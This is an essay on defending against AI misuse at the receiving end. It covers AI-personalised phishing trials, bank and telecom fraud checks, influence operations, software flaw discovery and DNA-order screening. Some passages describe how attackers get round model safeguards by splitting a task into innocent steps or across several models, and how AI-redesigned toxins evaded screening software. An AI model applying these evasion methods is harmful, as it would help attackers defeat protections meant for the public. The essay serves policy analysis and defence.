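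The right release policy probably depends on what the model can do. Open release seems acceptable for a model that mainly makes scam emails cheaper to produce, because mail filters and pressure on payments still work and the benefits are large. If a model is much better at breaking into computers than earlier open models, a staged release over several months would give defenders time to use it first. The case for withholding weights is much stronger if tests show that a model substantially helps users make a pathogen, because defenders can't patch that problem during a delay and a single user who never contacts a provider could do enormous harm.

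## Defences at the receiving end

Mail services never controlled the programs that spammers used, so they defended the inbox. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most defences against AI misuse should similarly be close to where the harm arrives. They argued this in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, and have since extended the argument.

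### What a model doesn't know

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only remind someone of a project deadline and ask them to open a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Other kinds of misuse raise the same problem. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary bioengineering. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that an attacker can give a model one innocent step at a time and combine the results in software the model has no access to. Access to users' personal data could help a model judge their intentions better, but it would also create new ways to steal that data.

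They accept some exceptions. Models should refuse to make images of child sexual abuse, for example, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think monitoring accounts is much easier than building a model nobody can misuse, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests and compare them with a real attack.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards make sense in the model and others elsewhere, and that ruling out either entirely doesn't help. AI agents have since strengthened his argument. In the Russian espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, the group used AI to register domains, set up phishing servers, watch for successful break-ins and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A provider that sees all of this has little doubt about its purpose. Attackers can split the work between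 several models, but they lose some of the convenience of an agent.

Another objection is that defending the receiving end moves the cost to people who earn nothing from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this. They think developers should bear some of the cost, but they see no legal way to make them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they suggest that governments have neglected such defences because these require many agencies and businesses to work together, while restricting an AI company may take only one order.

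*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers become able to build them, and recommends adapting society as a complement to those controls. The table shows who would have to adapt.

| Misuse | Main defence | Who runs it | Who pays | Does it work against open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
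| Phishing | Mail filters, secure logins | Mail services, employers | The same organisations | Yes, but the wording gives less away |
| Fraud | Payment delays, caller checks | Banks, telecom companies | Those companies and their customers | Yes |
| Influence operations | Removing fake accounts | Social media platforms | The platforms | Yes |
| Software attacks | Fixing flaws | Developers write fixes, owners install them | Both, and often volunteers | Yes, once the owner installs the fix |
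| Biological weapons | Screening DNA orders | DNA synthesis companies | Those companies and their customers | Yes, if the attacker has to order DNA |

### AI-written phishing

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to get money. The researchers studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected. They calibrated their AI-text detectors on emails from before the launch of ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written.

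Filters therefore still catch a lot of AI-written mail. But the sample contains only emails that Barracuda detected, so it can't be used to estimate how many got through. Filters that rely heavily on wording do seem vulnerable to AI-rewritten spam. In one experiment, SpamAssassin, a long-established free filter, accepted up to 73.7% of spam that a language model had rewritten. Replacing words from a dictionary fooled it at most 0.4% of the time.

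*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of personalised AI phishing, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. The researchers' software searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five results. Small open-weight models then wrote a profile of the person, chose an invented sender and drafted an email. For comparison, a security researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and other employees got a generic email.

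| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | about 10% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. However, most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who may behave differently. Among employees with public information, about 5% clicked on generic emails written by a person and about 7% on those written by AI. Personalisation raised the click rate in this group by a factor of between 1.5 and 2, though this comparison is based on a few hundred people.

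AI's larger advantage is its lower cost. Each personalised email it wrote cost about 3 cents, or 30 cents per click. At $30 an hour for the researcher's time, an email the researcher wrote cost $3.50, or about $14 per click. The researcher's emails were better, but a criminal with a fixed budget would get almost 50 times as many clicks from the software.

The university set its spam filter to let the emails through during the trial. When the researchers tested the filter on the emails, it flagged only 1 of 3,949. That result is alarming, but the links led to harmless training pages, so the filter had no malicious website to detect. Real campaigns also leave traces that build up as more people receive the emails, so the first recipients are much less safe than later ones. Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names alone could have identified their campaign, because the software reused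 them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported far higher click rates among 101 participants. Fully automated emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The German employees had also received a warning about phishing a week before the trial, and the small models that targeted them were weaker than the best commercial ones.

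More personal information doesn't always help the attacker. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written phishing emails on 180 American workers, who knew what the emails were. The simplest emails mentioned only the workplace. More personalised versions added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. With each addition, the odds that participants said they would click rose by 28%, so all three roughly doubled the odds. But a wrong or vague detail made people suspicious. In the German trial, employees with the most public information clicked about half as often as the others, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails.

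Some people will click on malicious emails no matter what the filter does, so employers also need to limit the damage a click can do. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving each account access only to what its owner needs. These measures help whether a person or an AI wrote the email, but they don't stop every attack. The Russian group got into email accounts by abusing a genuine sign-in process in which the victim approves the attacker's device.

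### Banks, telephone companies and fraud

A scammer who persuades somebody to pay still has to get the payment past a bank. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud. The delay gives staff time to call the customer and the customer time to talk to someone other than the scammer. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the name on a transfer matches the name on the account. This catches a scammer who claims to be the victim's electricity company but gives an account in another name.

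Telephone companies can block calls from abroad that display a local number and refuse to deliver texts under a bank's name unless the bank sent them. Since January 2023, Singapore has required organisations to register any name they send texts under, and phones there mark texts from unregistered names as likely scams.

British rules also give banks a financial reason to stop criminals from opening accounts. Banks must usually refund victims of domestic transfer fraud up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the bank that holds the criminal's account loses money too. Email never had such a rule, and model providers don't have one either.

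These checks fail when the victim trusts the scammer more than the bank. Scammers often coach victims to say that a payment is for building work, or to move the money to a cryptocurrency exchange first. Even a check that stops many payments may leave the scam profitable. In the earlier example, a scam conversation brought in $5 on average and used 20 cents of tokens. If banks stopped half the payments, victims would lose half as much, but the scammer would still collect an average of $2.50 per conversation.

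Companies at the receiving end can also help model providers find abusers. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI says that a lead from WhatsApp started its investigation of a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. WhatsApp could notice suspicious accounts without knowing which model had written the messages.

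### Propaganda that few people see

Propagandists need an audience, and AI helps them less with finding one than with producing text. When OpenAI exposed several influence operations in 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo said AI could increase their output and improve their translations but didn't solve the problem of distribution, according to KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Meta banned Stoic, the Israeli company behind one of the operations, from its platforms, which would have worked equally well if Stoic had used an open-weight model or hired more writers.

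Later evidence mostly fits this view. OpenAI investigated a campaign that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. It rated the campaign Category One, the lowest of six levels on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. The posts stayed on one platform, X, and most of those OpenAI identified got little or no visible response.

OpenAI can measure only the influence operations it finds, and one that passed for a genuine movement might never enter its sample. Likes and replies don't show whether a post changed anyone's mind. Some operators now try to reach someone else's audience instead of building their own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage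 interactions across several platforms.

A platform can detect that one person runs 500 accounts even if every post is well written and true. It has more trouble with a real influencer who has fake followers, because removing them leaves the influencer's posts and genuine followers in place. Platforms also have mixed motives, since they earn money from activity and fake accounts create some of it.

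### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A mail service can start blocking a new scam within minutes. Fixing a software flaw takes longer, because somebody has to write and test the fix, and millions of people may then have to install it.

Criminals take advantage of that delay by racing to break in before owners install the fix. Anthropic lists mass attacks on newly fixed flaws among the methods of opportunistic hackers. A large organisation can restrict access to its systems in the meantime. A restaurant that hasn't updated its website's server since 2021 can't do that, and it may remain vulnerable for years.

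IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that AI may find software flaws faster than people can fix them. If the volunteers who maintain a program can fix 20 flaws a month and AI tools report 50, then after six months 180 known flaws will be waiting for a fix. Paying more people to write and test fixes would shorten that queue, while another tool for finding flaws would add to it.

Many old flaws may still be undiscovered. MP-IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos* notes that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the widely used video software FFmpeg. Once users install a fix for such a flaw, attackers can't exploit the flaw, whichever model they have.

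Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about this race. For years, automated tools have outperformed people at finding some kinds of flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, and want AI-assisted security testing to reach them too. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* recommends making full use of "adaptation buffers", the periods before a dangerous capability spreads widely. The months before open-weight models catch up would be one such period.

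Organisations can also protect software they haven't yet fixed, but some of their usual methods now work less well. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* reports Anthropic researchers' warning that defences which only make an attack tedious fail against a machine, because it doesn't get tired. Disconnecting a system from the internet still works because it blocks remote attacks outright.

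### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA by sending its sequence to a manufacturer. Many manufacturers compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If part of an order matches, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and the company can refuse the order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to screen orders, and the consortium has estimated that they represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

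This check comes after any use of a model, so it works the same way whether the customer relied on Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. Its main weakness is incomplete coverage. Screening has been voluntary in most countries, and a company that screens carefully has to pay staff to do it and loses orders to companies that don't. A 2024 American framework applied only to buyers with federal research funding, and the White House ordered a revision in May 2025. A company also can't normally see what a customer has ordered elsewhere, just as a model provider can't see a user's accounts with its rivals.

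Even companies that screen orders miss some dangerous ones. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT made public in 2024, 36 of 38 companies supplied fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI design tools could alter toxins on a computer so that screening software failed to recognise them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the altered toxins most likely to work. Missing 3% may be tolerable for a spam filter, but not necessarily for DNA screening. Desktop DNA printers create another gap, because their users may never place an order with a company, which leaves any screening to the machine itself.

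Moulange argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that causing harm with biology takes much less effort than preventing it, which is a broader reason for doubt. He cites a RAND paper that found five major differences between attack and defence, four of which favour the attacker.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information was never the hardest part, since an attacker also needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some support for this. It cites a laboratory trial in which AI helped with particular tasks but had no significant effect on completing three core tasks together. The same post reports that an early version of GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts tested on a set of virology questions. Knowledge is therefore getting easier to obtain,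 while laboratory work remains an obstacle for now. Screening works as long as attackers need materials that someone can track. The post raises the concern that the whole process could eventually become cheap, fast and local, leaving nothing to screen.

### How many misses are tolerable

The same miss rate can be excellent against spam and terrible against a pandemic. A simple formula shows why:

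expected harm = attempts × share that gets past the defences × harm per success

Suppose a fraudster sends a million emails, and each one that reaches an inbox causes an average loss of $2. A filter that stops 99.9% of them cuts the expected loss from $2 million to $2,000.

Now suppose that over the next few decades 100 people would each kill a million others with a pathogen if nothing stopped them. Defences that stop 99.9% of them leave

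100 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths.

There is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds. To reduce the expected number of deaths to one, the defences could miss no more than 1 attempt in 100 million. If only one person would otherwise succeed, instead of 100, defences that stop 99.9% of attempts still leave 1,000 expected deaths.

No single defence is likely to be that good, so the number of separate defences matters. Suppose a provider's safeguards miss 5% of these people and DNA screening misses 3%. If the misses are independent, 0.15% get past both, which leaves 150,000 expected deaths. With an open-weight model that has no working safeguards, only the screening remains, and expected deaths rise to 3 million. The misses probably aren't independent, because someone skilled enough to fool one defence is more likely to fool the other, so adding the provider's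 safeguards may reduce expected deaths by less than a factor of 20.

For spam and most phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the main defence should be at the receiving end, because mail services can tolerate some misses and learn from them. For biology, there is a stronger case for both keeping the model's safeguards and improving the screening, even though each will sometimes fail.
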